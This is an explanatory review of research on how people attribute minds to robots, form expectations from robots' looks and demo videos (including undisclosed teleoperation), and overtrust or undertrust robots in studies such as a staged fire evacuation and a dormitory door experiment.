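Of the 89 respondents with no experience of robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. Individual answers clustered near the ends of the slider, so people generally chose one kind of explanation for a scene instead of mixing the two. Their scores had no significant relationship to age, education or performance on two tests of inferring other people's mental states. Familiarity with robots also made no significant difference, but only 17 respondents had any, which is too few to rule out a modest effect.

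It is hard to say whether 41 is high, because there is no human score to compare it with. The researchers tried the questionnaire with a person in iCub's place, but participants found it very odd to read mechanical explanations of human behaviour. In an earlier experiment that Marchesi and colleagues describe, participants read about a person or a humanoid robot doing things like baking a fantastic cake or burning it. They explained the behaviour of both the person and the robot in similar mental terms, but were less confident in their answers about the robot.

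InStance also asks people to judge photographs at their leisure, which may be quite unlike meeting a robot, as *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* points out. The later version in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) still uses photographs.

Researchers can use brain imaging to study people during an interaction without asking them what they think. In *Can Machines Think?*, Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008) scanned 20 young men as they played a game against four opponents: a computer, a pair of button-pressing arms made from Lego, a child-sized robot called BARTHOC Jr. with a human-like face and hands, and a man.

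The game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice. Both got 20 points if they cooperated and nothing if they both refused. If only one cooperated, he got 10 points and the other got 20. Refusing never earned a player more points than cooperating, but it could put him ahead of his opponent. The researchers told the men to win each series and to reach a high score, which gave them reason to use both buttons and to think about what the opponent would do next.

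Each man first met all four opponents across a table, then went into the scanner believing he was still playing them through a cable. In fact, every opponent's moves were random. Two brain areas associated with thinking about other minds were least active when the men played the computer, more active with the Lego arms, more active again with BARTHOC, and most active with the man. One area is near the back of the right side of the brain, and the other is in the middle of the frontal lobe. The players also found the more human-like opponents more fun and more intelligent. One player complained that BARTHOC always knew what he was playing, and some waved to it afterwards.

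Since the moves were random, these differences can't have come from how well the opponents played. Krach and colleagues attribute them to appearance, but BARTHOC had also turned towards whoever was playing during the introduction, so movement may have contributed. The brain activity also doesn't prove that the men thought the machines had minds. Krach and colleagues mention a suggestion from earlier research that these areas may instead help people reason about the hidden states of any system, human or not. The men also played similarly against all four opponents, cooperating about 40% of the time.

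*Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes another imaging study that also compared a human, a robot and a computer program, but in which only the human partner engaged the brain areas for thinking about minds. The two results could differ because of the robots or the tasks. Chance could also play a part, since a sample of 20 is small.

*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviews 155 studies. People generally attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, as in Krach's experiment, though how socially a machine behaves seems to affect this order. Attribution also depends on the person's age and motivation, and on the robot's looks, behaviour and identity. The review found that some of the conflict between studies comes from their methods, since what people report can differ from what their behaviour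 or brain activity suggests.

### What people mean by it

Someone who says that iCub is curious may mean it literally, may be using a convenient way to predict what the robot will do, or may be playing along with a character. Researchers disagree about how to tell these cases apart and, to some extent, about what it means to attribute a mental state.

Datteri argues that people can't attribute a belief to a robot without thinking that the robot really has it. In Datteri's view, to attribute a belief is to believe something about the robot. It can't be the same as saying "the robot believes it is raining", or as any other particular action, because someone can attribute a belief while standing there in silence. If John attributes a belief to the robot, then John believes that the robot has it, which already commits him to the belief being real.

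We can learn little from this argument about how many people think robots have minds, and Datteri does not claim otherwise. People can still say that a robot is curious without believing it. He also allows for what philosophers call acceptance, which means choosing to treat something as true for some purpose. A man who hallucinates a dog in his living room may still believe it is there, but accept his doctor's word that it isn't and go to hospital. Similarly, to predict where a robot will go, an engineer could accept that it "wants" to recharge without believing it.

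In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish speakers to choose the statement that best matched their view of today's robots, then to do the same for robots in principle, including future ones.

| View | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They have, or can have, thoughts and intentions | 3 (5%) | 12 (18%) |
| Don't know | 16 (24%) | 20 (30%) |
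| They lack, or cannot have, genuine thoughts and intentions | 47 (71%) | 34 (52%) |

Few people in this group, then, took talk of robot thoughts literally, though a quarter would not rule out that today's robots have thoughts. The participants next considered 15 statements about thinking, including one on whether it requires a nervous system, and were asked again whether robots could in principle have thoughts. Sixty of the 66 kept the same view. The researchers suggest that such stability is more typical of belief than of acceptance, but people may simply repeat an answer they gave a few minutes earlier. This was also a convenience sample, and the participants were answering a survey rather than reacting to a robot in front of them.

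In an earlier paper that Datteri quotes, Thellman and Ziemke defend the view that talk about mental states is mainly a way to explain and predict behavior. They point out that there is no evidence that people's ability to predict a robot's behavior depends on whether they think its mental states are real. Datteri replies that a lack of evidence is a good reason to look for some. Thellman and Ziemke's view explains how someone can call a robot curious and then tell a researcher that robots have no thoughts, but it is less able to explain why people wave goodbye to a robot, since waving doesn't help them predict anything.

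Clark and Fischer think people respond to a social robot as if it had a mind because they treat it as a depiction of a character, like a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. They give the example of Michelangelo's David, which a viewer can think of as a block of marble, a statue of a man, or David preparing to fight Goliath, switching easily between the three. People can likewise think of a robot as a machine made of metal and plastic, a likeness of some kind of creature, or the character they imagine when they deal with it. Viewers of a painting imagine themselves in another place, but people imagine the character of a puppet or robot in the room with them, where they can talk to it.

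One of Clark and Fischer's examples is a wheeled robot called Smooth, which approached three Danish adults and offered them water in English. One of them, whom they call Beth, took a glass. One of her companions walked round the back to see what the robot was carrying, and the other kept his distance. When the robot said "Cheers!", Beth said it back and lifted her glass, though Smooth had no arms. Then she spoke to her friends in Danish while still smiling at the robot, which Clark and Fischer say would be very rude in front of a person. They think she played along with the character and then stopped. But people sometimes talk among themselves in their own language in front of a foreign waiter, so her switch to Danish may not show that she had stopped.

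Clark and Fischer also draw on a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, in which 90 children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it, so at least about half must have said both. Asked whether it was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not choose. One child called it "half living, half not". Clark and Fischer's explanation is that "Robovie" can refer to either the character, which has feelings, or the machine, which can be sold.

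The journal published more than two dozen commentaries with Clark and Fischer's paper. Some critics replied that people in real encounters treat robots as actual social agents, or that ordinary social thinking explains these encounters without any special process for depictions. Others argued that people put robots in a category of their own, which would fit the 38% who declined to call Robovie either living or not living. Another objection is that robots really do the things people credit them with, such as greeting hotel guests. Beth drank real water, which an imaginary waiter could not have served. Clark and Fischer can reply that the machine carried the glass while the character offered it, but then pretence explains only part of what happened.

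*Who's there?* questions whether depiction sets robots apart from people, since all social interaction involves depicting roles. A human waiter also plays a part, but he can drop it and answer as himself if a guest asks what he really thinks of the soup. It is much less clear who would answer if Smooth dropped its role.

Asking people whether a robot is curious can't settle the dispute, because they could say yes for any of these reasons. Their later choices would be more informative. A literal belief that the robot has feelings should affect choices that involve neither prediction nor play. For example, people might give up some of their pay to prevent the robot from being damaged after they have left for good. They should also change their minds if they learn that every response came from a fixed script.

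If people talk about a robot's mind only to predict what it will do, they should stop when they get a better way to predict it. Researchers could test this by teaching people a simple mechanical rule for the robot's behavior and paying them for accurate predictions. Waytz and colleagues paid people for accurate predictions, and the payment made them see the robot as more human-like. But as Waytz describes the experiment, participants had no competing rule.

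The depiction account predicts that people's answers will depend heavily on how a question is worded. An interviewer could ask children separately about the machine and the character they had been talking to. Children who were playing along should say that only the character has feelings, and they should say the same about a hand puppet when they can see the puppeteer. If they still say that the machine has feelings, pretence does not fully explain their answers.

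The most direct evidence so far comes from comparing what people say with what they do. In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a robot correctly work out where a ball was, which required second-order reasoning, or thinking about what one person believes about another's beliefs. Seeing this changed what participants said about the robot's mind, but not how they played a game with it. This is easier to explain if they were speaking loosely or playing along than if they had come to believe their opponent was cleverer. The same person may also respond differently at different moments, as Beth seems to have done within a single drink, so an experiment that questions people only once could easily miss the change.

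## How looks and demonstrations shape what people expect a robot to do

Before you hand a robot a wet plate, you have to guess whether the robot will drop it. Most people have never used a robot that could take a plate, so they judge by how the robot looks and what they have seen it do, often in a video. They fill in the rest from what they know about people, which causes many of their mistakes.

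### From one performance to a range of abilities

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, distinguishes performance from competence. Performance is how well someone or something does a particular task, and competence is the wider range of things they could do. Brooks (2017) points out that people infer competence from performance all the time and are usually right. If a stranger in a foreign city gives you sensible directions, you might ask them how to pay on the bus. If a shop assistant sends you to the garden tools when you asked for electrical fittings, you will ask someone else about the bathroom fixtures.

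People apply the same reasoning to robots. Someone who sees a robot do a backflip thinks of the abilities a person would need to do one, such as strength, balance and coordination. They then predict that the robot can do other things a person with those abilities can do, such as open a door and walk through it.

If a gymnast can do a backflip, we can usually assume they can open a door, because almost every gymnast has been opening doors since childhood. A robot doesn't have those years of practice, and its engineers may have worked on the backflip but never on opening doors.

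A backflip is also easier for a robot than it looks. A robot that leaves the ground at 3 metres per second is in the air for about 0.6 seconds, so it has to turn at nearly 600 degrees per second to land on its feet. That is fast, but the engineers know the robot's weight and limb lengths and can choose a flat floor, so they can work out the push-off in advance and rehearse it thousands of times in a simulator.

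They can't do this for a door handle the robot has never seen. It might be a knob or a lever, stiff or loose, and the door might open either way and have a spring that pushes back. The robot can discover some of this only by touching the handle, and then it has to adjust its grip without losing its balance.

A robot's ability to do a backflip is poor evidence that it can open a door. *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, agreed that a backflip is much easier to program than climbing stairs. Pathak has a reason to stress the difference, because his company sells software for the harder kind of problem. But Joydeep Biswas, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, made a related point in a discussion published by AIhub (2026). He said that humanoid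 robots have improved sharply in the past few years and that most now learn to walk in simulation, but that they are rarely the best choice for a real task.

Brooks gave the example of a program that, in 2017, could label a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" but could not answer questions about what shape a Frisbee is or whether a person can eat one. Today's language models answer such questions easily. How far a machine's ability at one task extends to others depends on how engineers built it, and that can change within a few years.

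Language models can also lead people to overestimate a robot's physical abilities, because a robot that runs one can explain how to load a dishwasher and still be unable to load it. People were already judging robots' physical abilities by their speech when that speech was much simpler. In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) showed 186 people videos of a robot fetching a meal from a microwave while an actor washed dishes nearby. The robot dropped the meal in half of the videos. It either kept quiet, warned the actor about its movements, chatted about basketball, or both warned and chatted. Viewers then rated its ability to do 14 physical chores, including laundry, pet care and child care, on a scale from 1 to 7.

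Viewers treated how the robot handled one meal as evidence of how it would handle laundry and pets. The average rating was 5.30 when the robot succeeded and 4.04 when it dropped the meal. That may be reasonable, since many of the chores involve picking things up. The effect of speech is harder to justify, because talking does not help a robot fold clothes. Robots that talked scored 4.74, and silent ones scored 4.35.

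Small talk also seemed to raise the stakes:

| What the robot talked about | Rating if it fetched the meal | Rating if it dropped the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Its own movements (warnings) | 5.18 | 4.14 |
| Basketball | 5.59 | 3.93 |

Some viewers said the warnings made the robot's limits clear, while others found it odd that a robot could chat like a person but not acknowledge that it had dropped something. The interaction between the factors was not significant, however, so the reversal in the table may be due to chance.

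People can also give a robot little credit for a real improvement. In a smaller study, Cha and colleagues showed 20 people the same robot taking either 2.3 minutes or half that time to fetch the meal. Viewers noticed the difference, but it barely changed their ratings. Some said the faster robot was still too slow, or that speed had nothing to do with its ability to do other tasks. Doubling the speed would be a large engineering advance, even though both times are slow by human standards.

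In 2016, Minae Kwon, Malte Jung and Ross Knepper reported two studies, with 674 participants in all, of how people generalise from a robot's skills. Both the robot's looks and its behaviour affected what people thought it could do. A robot that showed a few human skills, such as speaking and taking turns, could lead people to misjudge its overall abilities. The researchers warned that better social skills could therefore make robots worse to work with, because people would expect too much of them.

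### What a robot's shape suggests

People form expectations of a robot from its looks before it has done anything. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, says that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do" and that people will not accept a robot that fails to live up to it. The Roomba, a flat disc with a handle, looks as if it can clean under a kitchen cabinet but can't climb stairs or wash windows, and all of that is true. The same company's military robot, the Packbot, has tracks like a small tank and looks able to cross rough ground. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Packbots drove up staircases covered in rubble.

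People may expect a robot with hands to use human tools, and one with a face to hold a conversation. Engineers often give robots a human shape because homes and workplaces are designed for people, so a humanoid could in principle use them as they are. Biswas accepts this argument but says it assumes humanoids that work well, and he thinks none exist yet. The shape may therefore reflect what the designers hope the robot will do more than what it can do now.

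A name can lower expectations. The engineers who developed the Roomba called it DustPuppy because a puppy tries hard to please but sometimes messes up. One of them recalled in Nautilus that they had hoped the name would make customers patient if the robot wasn't perfect. The company then hired a firm to find a more commercial name.

Some buyers now have to decide whether to order a robot before they can try a finished one. The news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the New York startup Tuesday Labs is taking $200 deposits on Voxel, a two-legged home robot that should cost about $20,000. A former Pixar animator advises on its personality. The robot still needs a major hardware redesign, and the company does not plan to deliver it before 2028.

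Looks may matter less once people have seen a robot act. Briggs (2015) argued in *Overselling* that behaviour can sometimes matter more than appearance in how much agency people ascribe to a robot. If so, making a robot look plainer will not prevent misunderstandings when it still behaves in ways people associate with a mind.

### When the robot falls short

Komatsu and Yamada (2011), in *Adaptation gap hypothesis*, proposed a simple measure of how far a robot departs from what people expected:

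adaptation gap = perceived ability after using the robot − expected ability before using it

They predicted that a negative gap would disappoint people and lead them to stop using the robot, while a positive gap would keep them interested. With no gap, people would regard the robot as just an instrument.

In one test of this, twenty Japanese students played a video game in which they had to guess which of three hills hid a coin. A robot beside them suggested an answer each time and was right 60% of the time. Ten students had AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which barked once, twice or three times. The other ten had a robot made from Lego Mindstorms, which beeped. An experimenter in the next room secretly controlled both robots.

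The two robots look very different, but the students expected about the same from each and liked them about equally. How much a student liked a robot depended on whether it had exceeded that student's own expectations. The table omits one student, whose expectations the robot met exactly.

| Students | Expected ability | Perceived ability | Change in liking, out of 63 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with a positive gap | 43% | 63% | +4.9 |
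| 10 with a negative gap | 69% | 51% | −3.4 |

This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence that expectations caused the change. The researchers sorted the students into these groups after the experiment instead of randomly giving them high or low expectations beforehand. People who give an unusually high first rating also tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, even if nothing has changed. And the questions about liking included how much confidence the students had in the robot, which is close to asking how capable it was.

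In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) avoided the sorting problem by setting people's expectations themselves. They led 24 people to expect either more or less from a robot, which was AIBO or the toy dinosaur Pleo. People with lower expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent. Confirmation bias predicts the opposite, that people told to expect a capable robot will see one. With only about 12 people at each level of expectation, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

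A short video is enough to set people's expectations of a robot. In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025) ran two online studies with 600 people in total. In videos of about two minutes each, they filmed Pepper, a humanoid on wheels, as a waiter, and Furhat, a stationary robot with a projected face, asking diners about their meal. In one version everything went well, and in the other the robot misunderstood people, behaved rudely and shut down partway through. As intended, the first version raised viewers' expectations and the second lowered them.

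In the second study, people watched one of these videos and then saw the robot fail at a new task. Half of them also heard it explain the failure. The explanation improved people's opinion of Furhat, especially among those who had expected little of it, but made little difference for Pepper. A company that shows customers only flawless performances may therefore find it harder to regain their good opinion after the robot fails.

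Companies have reasons not to set expectations as low as possible. Dennler, Ruan and colleagues point out in *MUFaSAA Dataset* that people will expect a robot to be useless if its design suggests too little. They may then never try it, and so never find out that it can do more than they expected. High expectations also help a company sell the robot, while the disappointment comes later. Brooks notes that an impressive appearance may attract investors even if it eventually puts off customers.

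### The uncanny valley

A robot that looks very human may make people uneasy as well as disappoint them. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people feel more affinity for a robot as it becomes more human-like, until it looks almost human. Then their affinity drops sharply and they find it eerie. He suggested that affinity rises again for something they can't tell from a healthy person. On a graph of affinity against human likeness, the drop forms what Mori called the uncanny valley. He thought movement would make the valley deeper.

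One of Mori's examples was an artificial hand that looks real but feels cold and boneless when you shake it. Its appearance leads you to expect the feel of a human hand. Nobody expects a plain metal gripper to be warm, even though it is just as cold.

In 2011, Wade Mitchell and colleagues tested this idea of a mismatch using videos of a robot and a person, each speaking with either a human or a synthetic voice. Viewers found the robot with the human voice and the person with the synthetic voice eerier than the two matching combinations. Because each face and each voice appeared in both a matching and a mismatched video, neither a creepy face nor a creepy voice alone can explain the result. The study does not show that the rest of Mori's curve is right, since the videos included nothing between an obvious robot and a real person.

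Evidence for the whole curve is mixed. Maya Mathur and David Reichling collected ratings of 80 real robots' faces and reported in 2016 that likability dipped as the faces approached human likeness. But in 2009, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro with an android built to look like him. People liked the android no less than the man, and no less when it moved more, contrary to both of Mori's predictions. A 2015 review by Jari Kätsyri and colleagues found little consistent evidence that almost-human things are generally eerie, but better evidence that mismatched features are.

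Researchers also measure different reactions, including eeriness, liking and affinity, and use different faces and robots, so a failure to replicate is hard to interpret. The mismatch explanation is better supported and more useful to designers. If a robot moves mechanically, human-like skin may make people more uncomfortable with it, and a plainer surface might match its movement better.

### When a person is at the controls

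All these inferences assume that the robot controls its own actions. A teleoperated robot that picks up a glass still shows that its hand can hold one, but the operator, rather than the robot, may have recognised the glass and noticed it slipping. The Packbots that operated door handles at Fukushima, for example, were under remote control.

When a person might be controlling a robot, a better performance can be evidence against autonomy. Suppose you think a person and software are equally likely to be in control, and that a person would complete the task 90% of the time and the software 30%. If you see the robot succeed, the probability that software was in control falls from 50% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Most viewers, however, will probably be more impressed by the robot when it succeeds.

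Partial teleoperation is harder to interpret. At an event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids walked among the guests, served drinks and chatted. Elon Musk presented the robots from the stage without explaining that people were helping to control them. Some guests found out by asking, and in one video a voice from a robot says a human is assisting it. Bloomberg later reported that the robots walked on their own but that Tesla staff remotely controlled some of their other abilities. A guest who saw a robot walk up by itself could easily have assumed that it was also chatting and serving drinks by itself.

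The Norwegian-American company 1X was more open about Neo, a soft-bodied home robot it put on sale in October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month. It said an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset could take over for chores Neo could not do. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) gives cleaning the bathroom and vacuuming as examples. The employee would see through the robot's cameras, so buyers also had to consider their privacy. None of the tasks Neo performed for a *Wall Street Journal* reporter was autonomous.

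Touretzky (2025) explains in *first humanoid home robot* that 1X planned to use operators until it had enough training data for Neo to work by itself. Customers would be paying for work that also helped to produce the software they had hoped to buy. Touretzky agreed with the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, who criticised this as a "fake it 'til you make it" strategy. 1X doesn't hide the operator from buyers who read the terms, but even they can't tell how soon the robot will manage without one, because that depends on research 1X hasn't finished.

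Many people who form an opinion of Neo will never read the terms. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), 1X's post of the launch video on X has had more than 69 million impressions, and its text does not mention whether the robot was acting autonomously. The same site tried to check ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous. One had a partial label, five had none, and the site could not check the last. The sample is tiny, the site is little known, and a missing label doesn't mean that a person was controlling the robot.

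Even an impressive video can leave viewers unsure what a robot can do. In October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree released a video in which its H2-X humanoid fights off an intruder and lifts a car off a trapped person. *Media Monitor* notes that the video never shows whether an operator was steering the robot. Unitree also claims that the robot has about eight hours of endurance, but the video's caption describes this as standing time.

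Even a video of a fully autonomous robot may not show how it usually performs. Brooks complains that viewers rarely learn how many takes a video required, and that some makers speed up the footage. One success is enough for a video, and a robot that succeeds an average of once in 20 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 takes. Customers need the robot to work nearly every time. A robot that does ten chores a day will fail about once a day if it succeeds 90% of the time, and about once every hundred days if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. Brooks estimates that robots need at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to become that reliable.

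Neo still depended on operators in late 2026. In July, 1X showed new hands for Neo with touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected Neo to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first. In late October, a year after the launch, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described Neo as controlled by an operator in a headset.

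## When people trust robots too much or too little

Someone who expects too much of a robot because of a video may waste $20,000, and someone who follows a lost robot through a smoke-filled building could be badly hurt. People can also trust a robot too little and keep doing work it would do safely.

### How closely trust matches reliability

In a 2004 review of research on people and automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is acting on that trust, such as handing a robot a glass instead of carrying it. Trust is calibrated when a person relies on the robot as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. Overtrust means relying on it more than that, and undertrust means relying on it less.

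Suppose a household robot carries glasses from the sink to the cupboard. It delivers 99% of dry glasses safely but only 70% of wet ones. In a typical week it carries 80 dry glasses and 20 wet ones, so its overall success rate is about 93%. The owner never drops a glass but would rather spend the time on something else.

| What the owner gives the robot | Share of all glasses | Expected breakages | Glasses left for the owner |
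|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 6.8 | 0 |
| A random 93% of the glasses | 93% | 6.3 | 7 |
| Dry glasses only | 80% | 0.8 | 20 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 100 |

An owner who gives the robot every glass trusts it too much with wet ones. An owner who gives it none trusts it too little with dry ones. The owner in the second row loses almost as many glasses as the owner in the first, even though they seem well calibrated because they rely on the robot exactly as often as it succeeds. The owner who does best knows when the robot is likely to fail. Lee and See called this the specificity of trust, the degree to which trust depends on a particular function or moment rather than on the machine as a whole.

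How much an owner should rely on a robot also depends on what a failure would cost. If a glass costs $2 and the robot has a 1% chance of dropping it when dry, the expected loss is 2 cents. Carrying the glass would take 10 cents' worth of the owner's time, so it is worth handing over. If the glass is wet and the chance of a drop is 30%, the expected loss is 60 cents, so the owner should carry it. The owner should also carry a dry $500 vase, because a 1% chance of a drop means an expected loss of $5. An owner who knows the robot's success rate exactly can therefore still overtrust it by underestimating the damage.

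People learn about rare failures slowly. After handing over 50 dry glasses, about 60% of owners would never have seen the robot drop one, and might reasonably conclude that it never does.

### Following a robot out of a fire

In the best-known experiment on overtrust, researchers at Georgia Tech staged a fire. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, asked each of 26 volunteers to follow a robot to a conference room. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot was brightly coloured and had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. It guided half of the volunteers badly, for example by leading them into the wrong room and circling twice before going to the right one.

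The volunteers then closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door found the robot outside, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs.

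All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. The researchers had expected those 13 to ignore it. With so few people, the true rate of following could be well below 100%. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot they had seen get lost, a group of 13 would all follow it about 5% of the time.

It is also debatable whether all 26 were wrong to follow the robot. It had taken a poor route to the conference room, but it got there, and during the fire it pointed to a real exit. Someone who sees smoke might reasonably assume that a guide robot has information about where the fire is.

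The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller, exploratory versions, which are better evidence of overtrust. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. People still followed it in the emergency. In another, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Volunteers questioned its directions only in this version, and most still did not leave the way they had come in. Some tried to follow the robot's directions, while others stood beside it. Across all the versions, about 95% of the 42 volunteers followed the robot or stayed with it.

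These results surprised the researchers because people had behaved differently in their earlier computer experiments. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015), Robinette, Wagner and Howard recruited people online to find their way out of two timed virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot guided either well in both rounds or badly in both. After a bad first round, 53% of people reported less trust, compared with 50% when the maze simulated an emergency. Reported trust closely matched whether people used the robot. Those who stopped using the bad robot were right to do so, since it would have failed them again.

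*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in real danger may make people more likely to overtrust a robot. That could be true, but the experiments also differ in other ways. The online players had to stop and decide whether they wanted a guide. The volunteers in the hallway faced a robot that was already pointing somewhere, and if they did nothing, they would be left standing in smoke.

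In a later experiment, described in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm while 112 people were taking part in what they thought was an ordinary robot study. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed it. This shows how readily people follow an evacuation robot, though following one to a real exit is not in itself overtrust. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people may also wait for a robot to arrive instead of leaving.

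Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that it is difficult to stage a convincing fire when people know they are in an experiment. They have been developing virtual-reality emergencies instead. These let researchers stage frightening events cheaply, but a person in a headset knows that the fire can't burn them.

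### Opening the door to a robot

In another experiment, the people who met the robot didn't know they were being studied until afterwards. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) put a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories. As people approached, it asked them to let it in. A hidden operator drove it and chose its replies from a short list. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

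In one version, the robot was plain. In another, it carried a box of cookies with the logo of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. In a third, it was already inside and asked to be let out. The table shows how often people helped, counting each group as one.

| Version | People on their own | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
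| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Cookie robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The low figure for people on their own may mostly reflect indifference rather than caution. Letting a robot out of a building is much less of a security risk than letting one in, yet only 40% let it out, and the difference from the 19% who let it in was not statistically significant. Many said they did not know what the plain robot was for and saw no harm in leaving it alone.

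In 15 of the 72 encounters, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger, since the dormitories had guards and staff. Probably few of them seriously expected an explosion, since people can say "it could be a bomb" in an interview without having believed it while holding the door. One woman admitted that she had let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat.

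The results also show a difference between what people think of a robot and what they do with it, as does an earlier experiment with a companion robot in a home. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had the robot behave either correctly or faultily, then make odd requests, such as asking people to throw away someone's private letters or pour orange juice into a flower pot. People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and trustworthy, but they were about as likely to do what it asked. The kind of request mattered more, and people were less willing to do things they could not undo.

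The faults damaged the trust people reported but had almost no effect on their visible behaviour. This gap is common enough to be a problem for the whole field. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025), in *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, note that researchers have identified many features that change people's attitude of trust, but that it is still unclear whether these also change behaviour.

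### Why people go along with it

People may obey a robot because they think it has knowledge or good intentions. They may also obey because it seems to have an official role, because they usually follow instructions, or because they assume the experimenters have made things safe.

There is fairly good evidence that people trust a robot more when it appears to have an official role. Several volunteers in the staged fire said they had followed the robot because of its illuminated "Emergency Guide Robot" sign, and the Georgia Tech researchers suspect that it became an authority figure. Similarly, the cookies gave the dormitory robot a reason to be there without making it more intelligent, and four times as many people on their own let it in when it carried them. The cookies also made its goal obvious, whereas people who met the plain robot complained that they could not determine its "intention".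 The disguise may have worked partly because it helped people see the robot as having a goal, although they may have been thinking of the company's goal.

There is less evidence that seeing a mind in the robot made people comply. Booth and colleagues asked people whether they thought the robot was acting autonomously. The answer did not predict whether they had opened the door, but it did predict whether they talked to the robot. Of those who thought a person was in control, 61% spoke to it directly, compared with 33% of those who thought it was autonomous. Most volunteers in the staged fire either credited the robot with knowing more than they did or made a judgement about its makers, saying that nobody would, or could, program it to lead people astray.

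An experiment with a driving simulator better isolates the effect of human-like features. In 2014, Adam Waytz and colleagues reported that people had more trust in a self-driving car's competence when it had a name, a gender and a voice, although these features didn't improve its driving. This shows that anthropomorphism can increase trust, but people may have different reasons for trusting a friendly car on a simulated road than for trusting a robot in a smoky hallway.

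Trust in the experimenters is a serious rival explanation for how people behaved in the fire experiment. In 1965, Martin Orne and Frederick Evans described participants who, when told to, tried to pick up a venomous snake and take a coin out of acid with their bare hands. The participants said afterwards that they had been confident the experimenters would not let them come to harm. Volunteers who saw smoke during a university study, and were given a robot by the researchers, could easily have thought the same. This can't explain the dormitory results, because nobody there knew about the experiment.

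Ordinary politeness may explain some of those cases. People often hold doors open for each other, even when they shouldn't. Booth and colleagues cite an American government report in which undercover agents tried to follow airport staff into restricted areas around 1999. The agents succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts, a higher rate than the robot's.

Researchers could test whether the robot itself matters by replacing it with something else that gives the same directions. If volunteers followed an illuminated arrow into the smoke as readily as they followed the robot, the robot's apparent mind would have little to do with their decision. If they abandoned a human guide who had got lost but stayed with a robot that had done the same, they would be more forgiving of the robot. None of these experiments made either comparison, so the best clues are still the sign and the cookies, which point to authority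 more than to mind attribution.

### Reliability, looks and charm

When Peter Hancock and colleagues combined the available results in 2011, they found that people's trust depended more on how well a robot performed than on what it was like. Trust had an average correlation of 0.34 with the robot's performance, which includes its reliability and failure rate, and only 0.03 with its attributes. These attributes include its personality and how close it is to the person as well as its human likeness, so the 0.03 doesn't reflect looks alone. The correlations also came from only a handful of papers. A 2021 update by some of the same researchers added more factors that significantly affect trust, including characteristics of the person and the setting.

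In 2021, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that human-like robot design had a medium-sized positive effect overall, mostly on how people perceived the robot. They found no benefit for how safe people felt or how well they did the task.

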